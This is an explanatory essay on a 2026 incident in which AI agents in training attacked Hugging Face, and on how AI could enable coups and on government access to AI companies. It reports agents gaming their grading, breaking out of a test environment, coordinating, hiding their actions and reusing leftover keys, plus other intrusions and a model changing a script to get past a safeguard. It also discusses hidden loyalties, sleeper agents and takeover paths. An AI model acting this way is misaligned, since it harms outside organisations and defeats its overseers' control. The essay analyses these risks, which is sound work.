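The shutdown went better. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 repositories the agents had used for messages. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of research models. It then found one more version, which it shut down on 29 July. OpenAI had missed a running model for six days, even though it was searching its own computers with full legal authority and willing staff. A government would have a harder job searching other people's computers.

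But the agents could do little to keep what they had taken. Many of their runs ended together early on 12 July, including those of every coordinator of the attack that investigators had identified. The investigators could not establish why. Activity against Hugging Face then fell sharply. An AI trying to keep control of a network would have to survive this kind of interruption. On 19 July, however, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. Material left on a server can therefore let a later system continue where an earlier one stopped, even if no single agent runs for long.

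### Other intrusions in 2026

Other AI companies have had the same problem as OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, and Meta and Google have disclosed intrusions too. The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens of further incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies. OpenAI's failures of supervision can't explain the incidents at other companies, but the companies train and test their models in broadly similar ways, so they may all have made some of the same mistakes.

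In June an OpenAI agent opened non-public government files on a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government has no legal control over OpenAI, which trained the agent. This is still very far from disempowering a state, because only reading files does not stop a government from paying doctors or giving orders.

### Two readings of the same events

Christiano thinks that the Hugging Face attack followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The agents were trying to get high scores, met an obstacle, worked together, escaped, attacked an outside company and ended up in control of the machines running their own test. According to Rob Wiblin's introduction to the lectures, Christiano identifies two main differences from a takeover attempt. The agents did not treat people as obstacles to overcome, and they were not trying to take complete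 control. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano thinks humanity could find it hard to recover from a similar incident with a much more capable model, which he called GPT-10.

With so much missing, the incident was extremely elaborate cheating. Christiano would reply that both could follow from the same desire for a high score. An agent that has taken over its grading has a reason to stop people from correcting the grade, and an agent able to stop them has less reason to hold back. The July agents never had to choose whether to resist, since nobody tried to stop them until the attack on Hugging Face was nearly over.

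Two writers who have spent much of their careers criticising predictions of environmental catastrophe give the sceptical reading in a Breakthrough Journal essay. They say they have no special expertise in AI, and they see little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. In their account, training had rewarded undetected cheating, which taught the models to cheat and cover it up. OpenAI then gave the agents impossible tasks, almost unlimited computing budgets and a poorly secured test environment, and turned off its usual safeguards. The agents used methods that human hackers have used for decades. Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, also told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

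OpenAI's report supports much of this. The research model had been in training while the earlier, accidental message board existed, so it may simply have learned that looking for other agents is useful. OpenAI also says that the guardrails in its commercial products would have flagged the activity as unsafe. But CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company concluded the breach was as much a failure of alignment (the models did not behave as their developers intended) as of security.

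The two sides therefore agree on most of the facts. Agents attacked Hugging Face without being told to, cooperated on a large scale, and tried to hide what they had done. They learned at least some of this behavior in training. Whether they had a will of their own matters less than the essay suggests, because Hugging Face would have suffered the same losses either way, and Christiano's argument assumes only a system that pursues high scores by any effective means.

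The essay's better sceptical argument is that every high-profile incident involved models in training, in settings designed to test their limits. If so, companies could prevent most of the danger by fixing their tests and keeping their safeguards on. The events of May count against part of this claim, because the first agent to try to break out was filling in a spreadsheet. But it was still in training and had accidentally been given an impossible task. The claim is also less reassuring about the situation that worries Christiano most, in which a company uses powerful internal models for research before it has built the safeguards for a public release.

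Some further evidence could separate the two readings:

- **People as the obstacle.** Researchers could run similar agents in a simulation where staff try to stop them. If the agents gave up, or left people alone and went on looking for ways to trick the grader, the sceptics' account would look much stronger. If they deceived the staff or locked them out, one of Christiano's two missing elements would be present.
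- **Different training.** A company could train a model without impossible tasks and with much better detection of cheating. If the behaviour disappeared, it was a fault that developers can repair. If it came back in a form that was harder to detect, the problem would lie deeper.
- **Ordinary use.** If released models with working safeguards almost never do this over many millions of tasks, the testing conditions probably explain most of what happened in July.

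The first results of this kind come from Astra, and they are mixed. Socket describes a simulation of 54,218 tasks in which Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour 34 times, or roughly once every 1,600 tasks, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 73 times. One of the flagged agents had changed a script to get past a safeguard. In AISI's simulation, however, Astra attacked targets outside its task more than four times as often as Sol did, so a model that behaves better in everyday work can evidently behave worse when it has the chance to attack.

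OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings, partly because models can sometimes tell that they are being evaluated. METR has called for companies to log such incidents and to let independent researchers investigate the motives behind the serious ones and how training produced them. The August investigation examined the agents' reasoning, but its agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

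## Who would hold the power: the AI, a company or a head of state?

Even if developers fixed every fault that the Hugging Face attack exposed, and AI systems did exactly what their owners asked, one of those owners could still use them to take power from a constitutional government. Reliable AI would even help someone plotting a coup, who needs forces that will follow the plan.

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho asks who will control those who control the AI. He illustrates the question with a television cartoon in which a superintelligent yogurt bargains its way to supreme power over the United States. Most viewers take the yogurt to stand for AI, but Carvalho thinks it better represents the people whom AI will make powerful. He calls the scenario he explores a tail risk, meaning an unlikely extreme.

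The most detailed account of how a few people could use AI to take over a state is Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. It assumes AI far beyond what existed in April 2025, able to beat top human experts at hacking, strategy and weapons design and to run robots that replace soldiers. It does not assume that AI is controllable. A leader who wrongly believed his systems were loyal might seize power with their help and then lose it to them, and only visibly unreliable AI would deter plotters from trying.

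### Coups without supporters

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, some with only a few battalions. Even coup attempts are rare in mature democracies, because soldiers there are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. The troops did not drag the lawmakers out, and the lawmakers voted to end martial law within about three hours.

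Forethought describes three mechanisms that would each remove a human check on coups.

| Mechanism | Who could most easily use it | Human check it removes |
|---|---|---|
| AI forces and officials loyal to one leader | A head of state or senior commander | People can refuse an illegal order, resign or leak it |
| Hidden loyalties built in by developers | The head of an AI company, or less easily a senior employee, an official or a foreign state | A plot needs many members, and any of them may talk |
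| Exclusive access to superior AI | Company executives or senior officials | Weapons and cyberattacks need teams of experts, who may refuse to help, and opponents can hire experts just as good |

A head of state could obtain loyal AI forces without mentioning a coup. Many presidents are commanders-in-chief, so a demand that military systems obey the president sounds proper. Developers might then train a system to follow both the law and the president without saying which takes priority. That is hard to settle in advance, because in a constitutional crisis the president and the courts may disagree about what the law is. Commanders may also dislike a weapon that decides for itself when to refuse orders. Today's military AI follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. If an army removed those operators and the AI still followed every instruction,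 nobody would be left to refuse an unlawful order.

Loyal AI officials could do similar damage more slowly. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers in full. With unlimited AI staff, a president could have every opponent's taxes and building permits checked while leaving supporters alone. He could also replace the people who run an electoral commission. Many of these steps might be legal, and few would look like a coup.

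Of the three mechanisms, AI forces loyal to one leader are probably the furthest off, because an army would first have to give machines real fighting power. But a few robot battalions might be enough if they could hold the capital and keep other units away.

### Loyalties that nobody can see

The head of an AI company has no army, but might influence the systems that an army later buys. In Forethought's account, the company first replaces its engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction. The chief executive tells this AI to make the next generation secretly loyal to him, an instruction that may be unethical but not illegal. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successors, and eventually one of them helps to design military systems. By the time the army's testers examine the model, it and its predecessors have been hiding their loyalty for several generations.

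This would be very hard today. Training a model to deceive its users takes a lot of technical work, colleagues would probably notice, and the deception is still basic and easy to discover. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they can act on it, but only as demonstrations.

A cruder form of tampering has already happened. xAI's Grok 3 once had an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Users spotted it quickly because it was written in plain English in the model's standing instructions. A loyalty trained into the model's weights would not appear there. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo worries that even a slight bias in chatbots could swing elections without anyone detecting it.

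Hidden loyalties are less likely than they first appear, because developers currently struggle to give a model the goals they want, even when they work in the open with large teams. A chief executive acting in secret would have to do better, and the loyalty would have to survive several rounds of retraining. He also couldn't rehearse the coup to see whether it worked. If developers learn to control AI much more reliably, his task will get easier, but methods for detecting hidden loyalties would probably improve too. The auditors' chances of finding a hidden loyalty in a model would depend largely on whether they had AI as good as the company's and could examine the model's internal workings.

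### What exclusive access would add

A small group could also gain power simply by having much better AI than everyone else. Its members could use the AI to hack an army's robots instead of buying the army's loyalty. If one company's AI had designed most of those robots in a hurry, many of them might share the same flaws, so finding a few flaws could let the group hack most of the force.

The group might not need robots. Plotters often win by convincing everyone that they have already won, so that hesitant officers don't resist. Forethought imagines an army in which nearly all officers consult the same AI adviser. Conspirators hack the adviser, and it tells every officer at once that the coup has broad support and is effectively over. The conspirators would then be shaping what officers believe about each other's plans, which officers in South Korea had to guess for themselves.

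Safety measures could help create this kind of inequality. A company that has built a dangerous hacking model will sensibly keep it from the public and most of its staff. Those restrictions may not bind the chief executive, who can ask for unrestricted access citing productivity, or a head of state, who can ask for it citing national security.

This argument doesn't require anyone to be plotting now. Forethought suggests that many leaders would try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity. The three mechanisms can also help create one another. AI openly loyal to a chief executive could build hidden loyalties into its successors, and a president with exclusive access to a brilliant AI political adviser could ask it how to get loyal robots past the legislature.

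### How a few months could become years

Cotra's 2026 post *Could a company overpower nations?*, on Planned Obsolescence, explains how a single company could gain that kind of advantage even though the leading companies are now close together. One company could stay the same number of months ahead while its lead in ability grew enormously.

Suppose one company is three months ahead of its nearest rival, so the rival reaches each level of ability three months after the leader. How far the leader advances in those three months depends on the speed of research.

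*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that algorithms normally become three times as efficient each year, so that after a year a company can get the same performance from a third of the computing power. At that rate, a company with a lead worth *m* months of normal progress has algorithms 3^(*m*/12) times as efficient as its rival's.

| Speed of research | Normal progress that a three-month lead is worth | Computing power the rival needs to match 1 unit of the leader's |
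|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3 months | 1.3 units |
| 2 times normal | 6 months | 1.7 units |
| 5 times normal | 15 months | 3.9 units |
| 10 times normal | 30 months | 15.6 units |

The row for twice the normal speed is close to the present, if METR is right about Anthropic. Stix and colleagues also use this speed as their example. They imagine AI raising the yearly gain in efficiency from threefold to ninefold, so that a normal year's progress takes six months.

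If AI progressed at five times the normal speed, a three-month lead would equal 15 months of normal progress, which is a very large gap. AI systems went from solving none of the UK AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking puzzles to solving most of them in about a year. A defender that far behind might have to protect a network from an attacker whose methods its own AI could not reproduce.

These calculations assume that the rival's research speeds up too, three months after the leader's. A rival that can't automate its research would keep falling further behind. But the calculations leave out ways a rival could shorten the three-month gap, such as hiring the leader's engineers, studying its products or stealing its model weights. They also depend on research speeding up by much more than anyone has yet measured.

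Cotra sees two ways the leading company could turn its advantage into power over a state. It could sell its AI to the police and the army until they could not operate without it. If the AI followed the company's wishes over the chain of command, the government would in effect be relying on double agents. Alternatively, the company could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the army.

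Selling AI to armies seems a more plausible way for a company to gain such power than building weapons in a secret factory. Armies already buy commercial AI. Secret weapons would take time to build and test, as Xing's objection about physical work suggests, and a government could raid the factory before they were finished. A large robot manufacturer would have a head start, though. Forethought imagines a company with a vast legitimate robot workforce whose chief executive orders the robots to make drones when faced with a plan to break the company up.

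A government that feared a coup by an AI company's chief executive might take over the company. The head of state would then control the most capable AI, perhaps with no close rival. Forethought points out that a government that merged all the leading projects into one could gain a lead of many years. Nationalisation would remove the risk of a coup by the chief executive, but it would make one by the head of state more likely.

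### Models that outsiders have not seen

A government can act against a company's lead only if it knows the lead exists, and companies have their most capable models before anyone else can try them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 and first told the public about it in early 2024. An Anthropic employee has said the company had a model as good as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT appeared.

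When research moved at its normal speed, these delays did little harm to the public's understanding of AI. If research ran ten times as fast, a six-month delay would hide five years' worth of normal progress. Customers, journalists and legislators would judge AI by a model that the company itself considered obsolete.

A regulator who thoroughly tested a company's released model would still know little about what people inside the company could do with an internal one. Stix and colleagues explain that an internal model may have different safeguards and far more access to the company's systems. Researchers often work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with every request, including harmful ones. The company might also let only its chief executive and a few trusted people use a model.

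Governments could watch for physical signs, such as large orders for chips or new power lines. But those signs might never appear if the progress came from better algorithms running on chips the company already had. Stix and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion inside a company might produce no warning visible to outsiders.

They admit that they found little public evidence about how companies use internal models, so they mostly describe what could happen. Complete secrecy is currently unlikely for two reasons. The leading companies have thousands of employees, and those who leave can talk. The companies also need income, and a rival's new product puts pressure on them to release their own. METR's investigation at Anthropic shows that outsiders can sometimes get access too, though only on the company's terms.

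Automated research would weaken the protection that employees provide, because the company would need fewer of them. It might also reduce the pressure to sell access to its models. Stix and colleagues think that a company able to replace hundreds of researchers with the equivalent of tens of millions could gain more from using its best model itself than from renting it out, particularly if that helped competitors.

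### Would rivals keep one another in check?

Prakash Narayanan, a former investment banker, thinks no AI can take control of the future, because AI is a "multiplayer game". Unlike the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, he expects rapid change, and he told Shapira that he expects recursive self-improvement within a year. But he thinks the market will restrain every player, because somebody has to pay for each datacentre and the physical world changes slowly. He compares stories of AI doom to perpetual motion machines. He was talking about AI escaping human control, but the same argument could apply to a company that tried to rule.

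The need for money constrains a company that relies on borrowed money, because it would have to explain to investors why it had stopped selling its best product. The constraint is weaker when progress needs no new datacentres, and it hardly restrains a head of state, who can raise taxes. Competition between suppliers doesn't restrain a head of state much either, because the government can buy from all of them.

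*By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* takes the opposite view. The essay imagines that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, builds the first artificial superintelligence (ASI), and the person in charge of training it decides to seize power. The president sends the army, but the AI defeats it. When Congress orders DARPA to hand over the AI, DARPA refuses. From then on, liberal democracy would survive only if whoever controlled the AI allowed it to.

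One reader replied that "strong default" overstates the case, and gave several reasons:

- **Many players.** Dozens of serious organisations in rival countries are developing AI, which looks more like the start of a messy contest than of a monopoly.
- **Winning is not governing.** The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and could not turn it into stable rule.
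- **The nuclear precedent.** People could have predicted from the atomic bomb that its owner would become a world dictator, and that did not happen.
- **Disloyalty inside.** People in the organisation have interests of their own, and they often respond to an illegitimate grab for power by leaking, leaving or sabotaging it.

The last objection is the strongest today, but it would weaken fastest because it depends on disloyal staff, whom the coup mechanisms would remove. The lessons of Vietnam and Afghanistan would still partly apply. American troops could win battles there but could not make people cooperate, and voters at home grew tired of the losses and expense. A ruler with robot soldiers would have no casualties and enough patrols, but might still find a hostile country expensive to run. The atomic bomb is a poor comparison for controlling people at home because it cannot be used to police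 a city.

Another reader thought *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* did not go far enough. The reader argued that a superintelligence could legally steer public opinion to any result, so elections could continue but mean almost nothing. This argument assumes persuasive powers far beyond anything Hackenburg and colleagues measured.

The objection about many players depends on how close together they are. The essay accepts that slow progress might preserve a balance if control of AI were widely spread at every stage and no new generation could overpower all the copies of the previous one. The lead-time figures give a rough idea of when the second condition would fail. Suppose the leader is three months ahead and has a quarter of the world's AI chips, while its rivals together have three times as many. If AI progresses at its normal speed, the leader's better algorithms don't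 come close to making up the difference. At four times that speed, the lead is worth a year of progress at normal speed, which makes each of the leader's chips as productive as three of its rivals' chips, and the two sides are level. At ten times normal speed, the leader is about five times as strong as all its rivals combined.

Real power depends on much more than chips and algorithms, so the exact crossing point means little. But the example favours the rivals by letting them pool everything they have at once. *On the Baker-Anthropic Conversation, Power Acquisition and Escape Velocity* considers how long that takes. Napoleon's France, Nazi Germany and imperial Japan all expanded faster than their opponents could organise, and each lost after it slowed down and its enemies combined. Even the United States and the Soviet Union, which deeply distrusted each other, fought on the same side against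 Hitler. The post concludes that a company or country could avoid such a defeat only if it became too strong to stop before the others had noticed the danger, agreed on a response and carried it out. The same rise spread over ten years would be much less likely to succeed.

One comment on the post identifies a further advantage for the leader. Copies of the same AI might cooperate much better than the members of a large organisation do, and better than a coalition of AIs from different companies could. Large organisations usually become clumsy as they grow because their members misunderstand and compete with one another.

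Competition is therefore good protection while the leading developers stay within a few months of one another, research speeds up only modestly and those behind can still combine. It fails if research speeds up so much that the leader can't be caught before a coalition forms. It may also fail if rising costs, government mergers or sabotage reduce the number of serious competitors. Competition also has drawbacks. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled races, one between a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Cotra warns that the closer the race, the less time each company has to make its AI safe.

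Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, are more confident in existing institutions. They argue that people who expect permanent catastrophe underestimate how markets and democracy have steered liberal societies past earlier predicted crises. The historical record counts in their favour, but in all of those crises governments and companies still needed very large numbers of people to carry out their orders.

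### A company with an army

Companies have governed countries before. Gautam Mukunda, writing for Bloomberg, compares today's AI companies with the British East India Company, which began as a trading business in 1600. It later minted coins, ran courts and collected taxes, and it had about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army. The Company's soldiers swore loyalty to it rather than to the Crown. In 1765 it gained the right to tax Bengal, and raised those taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people.

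The Company had many rivals, but they failed to keep its power in check because it could deal with them one at a time. It fought the French East India Company and several strong Indian states. A lasting alliance among those states might have stopped it, but the Marathas and Hyderabad instead joined the Company in a war against Mysore in the early 1790s. By 1818 the Company had broken the power of the Marathas as well.

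The East India Company also had friends in the British Parliament, where nearly a quarter of the members of the House of Commons owned its shares or took its money in the 1770s. Parliament still tightened its control of the Company in the following decades, placing it under a government board in 1784 and ending most of its monopoly on trade with India in 1813. In 1857 many of the Company's Indian soldiers rebelled. Britain suppressed the uprising and took over the Company's territory and army.

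The East India Company's rule ended partly because its soldiers turned on it, which robot soldiers might never do. Britain was also far stronger than the Company at home, where the directors lived and Parliament could change the Company's charter. The comparison with AI is weakest on this point, because the Company never threatened the government in London. It overpowered governments in India, whose people had no vote in the Parliament that could have restrained it.

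## What have AI companies said about government access, and how has it changed?

US AI companies have mostly decided for themselves what officials may see and use. The US government has much weaker powers over them than Britain had over the East India Company from 1784, when it set up a board that could read the directors' letters to India and change them before they were sent. People use "government access" to mean both a right to buy a model and a right to inspect or stop one, though these rights are very different.

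### Seven kinds of access

| Kind of access | What the government can do | Effect on a system able to disempower the state |
|---|---|---|
| Buying a product | Use a model for its own work | Improves the government's defences, but makes it depend on the seller |
| Setting the terms of use | Decide what people may do with a model | Restrains users, but not an AI that ignores its instructions |
| Testing before release | Examine a model before customers get it | May reveal dangerous abilities, but the company may already have used the model for months |
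| Seeing internal models | Follow what the company has built and how it uses it | Gives the earliest warning, if officials can act on it |
| Holding the weights | Run the model without the company | Stops the company from cutting the government off, but adds a copy that thieves could steal and keeps any hidden loyalty |
| Vetoing release | Forbid sale or publication | Slows the spread of a dangerous model, but leaves it running inside the company |
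| Owning the company | Direct its research, staff and products | Takes power from the chief executive and gives it to whoever runs the government |

A government that only tests finished products may learn about a dangerous system late. Suppose a company finishes a model in January, uses it for its own research, gives it to government testers in April and releases it in mid-May. Testing starts six weeks before customers get the model, but three months after the company began using it. During those three months, the model could have deceived its developer or helped an executive plot.

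A veto over release could even increase a company's lead. The company could keep using the blocked model to build the next one, while rivals could not study it and nobody else could use it for defence. The veto makes more sense when the main danger comes from customers, as with a model that would help anyone hack a hospital.

Inspecting internal models would fill much of this gap. But even a government that owned the company would have to control the AI. It would face the same difficulty as the company's engineers, because nobody fully understands these systems, and it might handle that difficulty worse.

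### Early promises and military work

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, voluntarily promised the White House that they would test their models internally and with outside experts before release, but this gave the government no veto. OpenAI and Anthropic went further in August 2024 by signing testing agreements with a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. As a result, within months American and British officials had tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release and published the results.

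Over roughly the same period, all four companies relaxed their rules on military work.

| Date | Company | Change |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI | Removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy, but kept a ban on developing weapons |
| June 2024 | Anthropic | Made exceptions to its usage policy so that selected agencies could use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis |
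| November 2024 | Meta | Opened its Llama models to US defence agencies and their contractors, despite a general ban on military use in its licence |
| February 2025 | Google | Dropped its 2018 promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms |

This is the clearest change in what the companies have said about governments. Armies are large customers, and Google's executives explained their decision by saying that democracies should lead in a global competition over AI, so the change doesn't show that the companies had come to see their models as a danger to the state. Selling to an army also doesn't let officials see the models a company keeps for itself.

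Meta had already given every government one of the strongest kinds of access by publishing Llama's weights. Meta could not enforce its licence on people who had downloaded the weights, and in 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese army adapted an early Llama model for military use.

### The two uses that Anthropic refused

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). By the following February, the military was using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. But the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, now insisted on "any lawful use". On 26 February Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, refused to allow two uses:

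- **Mass domestic surveillance.** The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. Amodei argued that AI could combine these scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life, automatically and on a huge scale, and that the law had not caught up.
- **Fully autonomous weapons.** These choose and attack targets with no human involved. Amodei did not reject them in principle. He said current models were not reliable enough, and that the department had not accepted his offer of joint research to improve them.

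Both limits are relevant to the risk of a coup by a head of state. A president who wanted to rule illegally would benefit from watching every opponent and from weapons that replace soldiers, who might refuse orders. But Anthropic could withhold only its own product, and the Pentagon could look for another supplier.

Former White House staffer Dean Ball explained the government's side in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*. Officials said they were not planning either use soon, but they objected to a private company limiting what the military could do. They also feared that Anthropic might withdraw Claude during an operation, or that its limits might apply to them through contractors who had built Claude into their products.

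One incident had already increased their distrust. In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson quotes a Semafor report that an Anthropic official discussed the American raid that captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro with an executive at Palantir, a contractor through which the government used Claude. The executive thought the official disapproved and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied having objected.

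The Pentagon threatened to label Anthropic a supply chain risk and to use the Defense Production Act to force it to remove the limits. Amodei called these threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential. Both descriptions can be true, since an unreliable supplier is most dangerous to an army that can't do without it. But the government can't sensibly ban a product and also force the company to supply it.

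On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. That ban could have cut Anthropic off from the cloud companies that run its models, but the formal letter was much narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, said it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. He announced that Anthropic would challenge it in court, and offered to keep supplying the military at nominal cost while it switched to another provider.

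In both statements, Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the military, and in the first he also said that the department could choose its own contractors. Anthropic held that a supplier may refuse to sell for certain purposes.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Hegseth's announcement. Its CEO, Sam Altman, defended the decision but admitted that "optics don't look good" (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman defends decision to strike Pentagon deal*).

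In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claimed stronger safeguards than Anthropic had obtained. It ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. But the published contract allows "all lawful purposes", wording that Anthropic had rejected. It bars the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control, so the limit might disappear if the department changed its policy. OpenAI says the contract refers to the rules as they stand today, but the published passages give a version date for only one of them, a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons.

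*OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, published in Transformer, called OpenAI's claim about surveillance "misleading at best". The contract changed on 2 March and now bars anyone from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement before using OpenAI's services. The critics had found a real gap in the first version, which mentioned neither purchased data nor this restriction on the agencies.

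OpenAI relies more on how it delivers the model than on these words. The model runs only in the cloud, OpenAI operates and updates the filters around it, and OpenAI staff with security clearances work alongside the military. In Windows on Theory's *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend*, Boaz Barak, who works at OpenAI but wrote in a personal capacity, said the real test would be these safeguards and whether OpenAI could monitor them. He thought the ban on autonomous weapons barely restricted the Pentagon, because a drone needs an onboard model that still works when an enemy jams its signals. He was more worried about a government replacing its tax inspectors with AI. A leader could order audits of political enemies, and each AI agent might see only one taxpayer's file, with no information about why it was chosen.

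The filters might catch a request to search millions of people's messages, but they would be less likely to catch the audits in Barak's tax example, because each one looks ordinary.

Altman has presented OpenAI as more willing than Anthropic to defer to the government. But he pledged not to carry out mass surveillance even if it became legal, and called the treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent", according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). He therefore claimed the same right to refuse as Amodei, while accepting a contract that made a confrontation less likely.

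Altman has also said that AGI might be better as a government project, an unusual view for the head of a private AI company. Such a project would give the government the strongest kind of access. But he didn't offer to hand over OpenAI, and the Pentagon contract leaves the company in control of both the model and its filters.

### The case in court

The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In April, an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026).

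Lin went further in her final ruling in August, finding that the designation before her was unlawful and that the government had used it to punish Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It found that the Pentagon had acted because negotiations had failed, not because of Anthropic's public statements.

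Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the two laws define the risk differently. The law in the California case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the one in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product. The Washington majority held that a supplier can fall under the second law without hostile intent, but the dissenting judge thought the law required it.

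The evidence before the court was fairly modest. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms of use. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that Anthropic later fixed the refusals. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after installation. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could offer updates.

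The court accepted that a company that trains a model may influence what users can do with it later, even without touching it again. People who worry about hidden loyalties make a similar point. The same concern applies to every supplier. OpenAI runs and updates the filters around the Pentagon's copy of its model, so by the court's reasoning it seems to pose at least as much risk as Anthropic did. According to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026), the government's lawyers argued that AI models are so enormous and opaque that the Pentagon can't evaluate them as it would a piece of hardware. If so, replacing Claude with another company's model doesn't solve the problem.

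Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They say that Hegseth announced his decision before supplying the reasons for it, and warn that companies will stop building safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation.

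On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably grant one, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the designation that the Washington court upheld remains in force.

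The Pentagon has meanwhile been replacing Claude. MeriTalk reported that it had finished about two thirds of the work by June, and it had set itself a deadline of 30 September, seven months after Hegseth's announcement. The change took months even though similar models were on sale and the old supplier offered to help. That could be far too slow during an intelligence explosion.

### Testing before release returns

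While one part of the government was removing Anthropic's models, another was trying to get more of them. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, describes how the administration's position changed. On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump cancelled President Biden's order requiring AI companies to test their models and share the results before release. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. Then Anthropic built Mythos, and by May 2026 the White House was discussing a formal review of new models.

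The administration also used something close to a veto. When Anthropic wanted to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to 120, the White House opposed this on security grounds. It also said Anthropic might not have enough computing power left to serve government customers, which the company denied. This second objection suggests that the government had begun to depend on the model.

On 5 May CAISI announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. Meta was not among the five companies with agreements. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may give the testers versions of their models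 with reduced safeguards or none. Tests of these versions, like the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Astra without its filters, show more about the danger to the state than tests of the public product would.

The government changed its position more than the companies did. OpenAI and Anthropic had accepted testing in 2024, before Trump took office, and Google had promised some form of outside testing in 2023. But Google did change, going from that general promise to a signed agreement with a government tester.

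Critics quoted by Platformer fear that the government could use a review to block models it considers "woke", or to get favours from companies. This fear is more reasonable because Judge Lin found that officials had already used one security power to punish Anthropic.

### The FAA, FINRA and the IAEA

In July 2026 the heads of three companies each named an existing organisation as a model for overseeing AI, and the three organisations have very different powers. Amodei chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind chose the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and Altman chose the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA).

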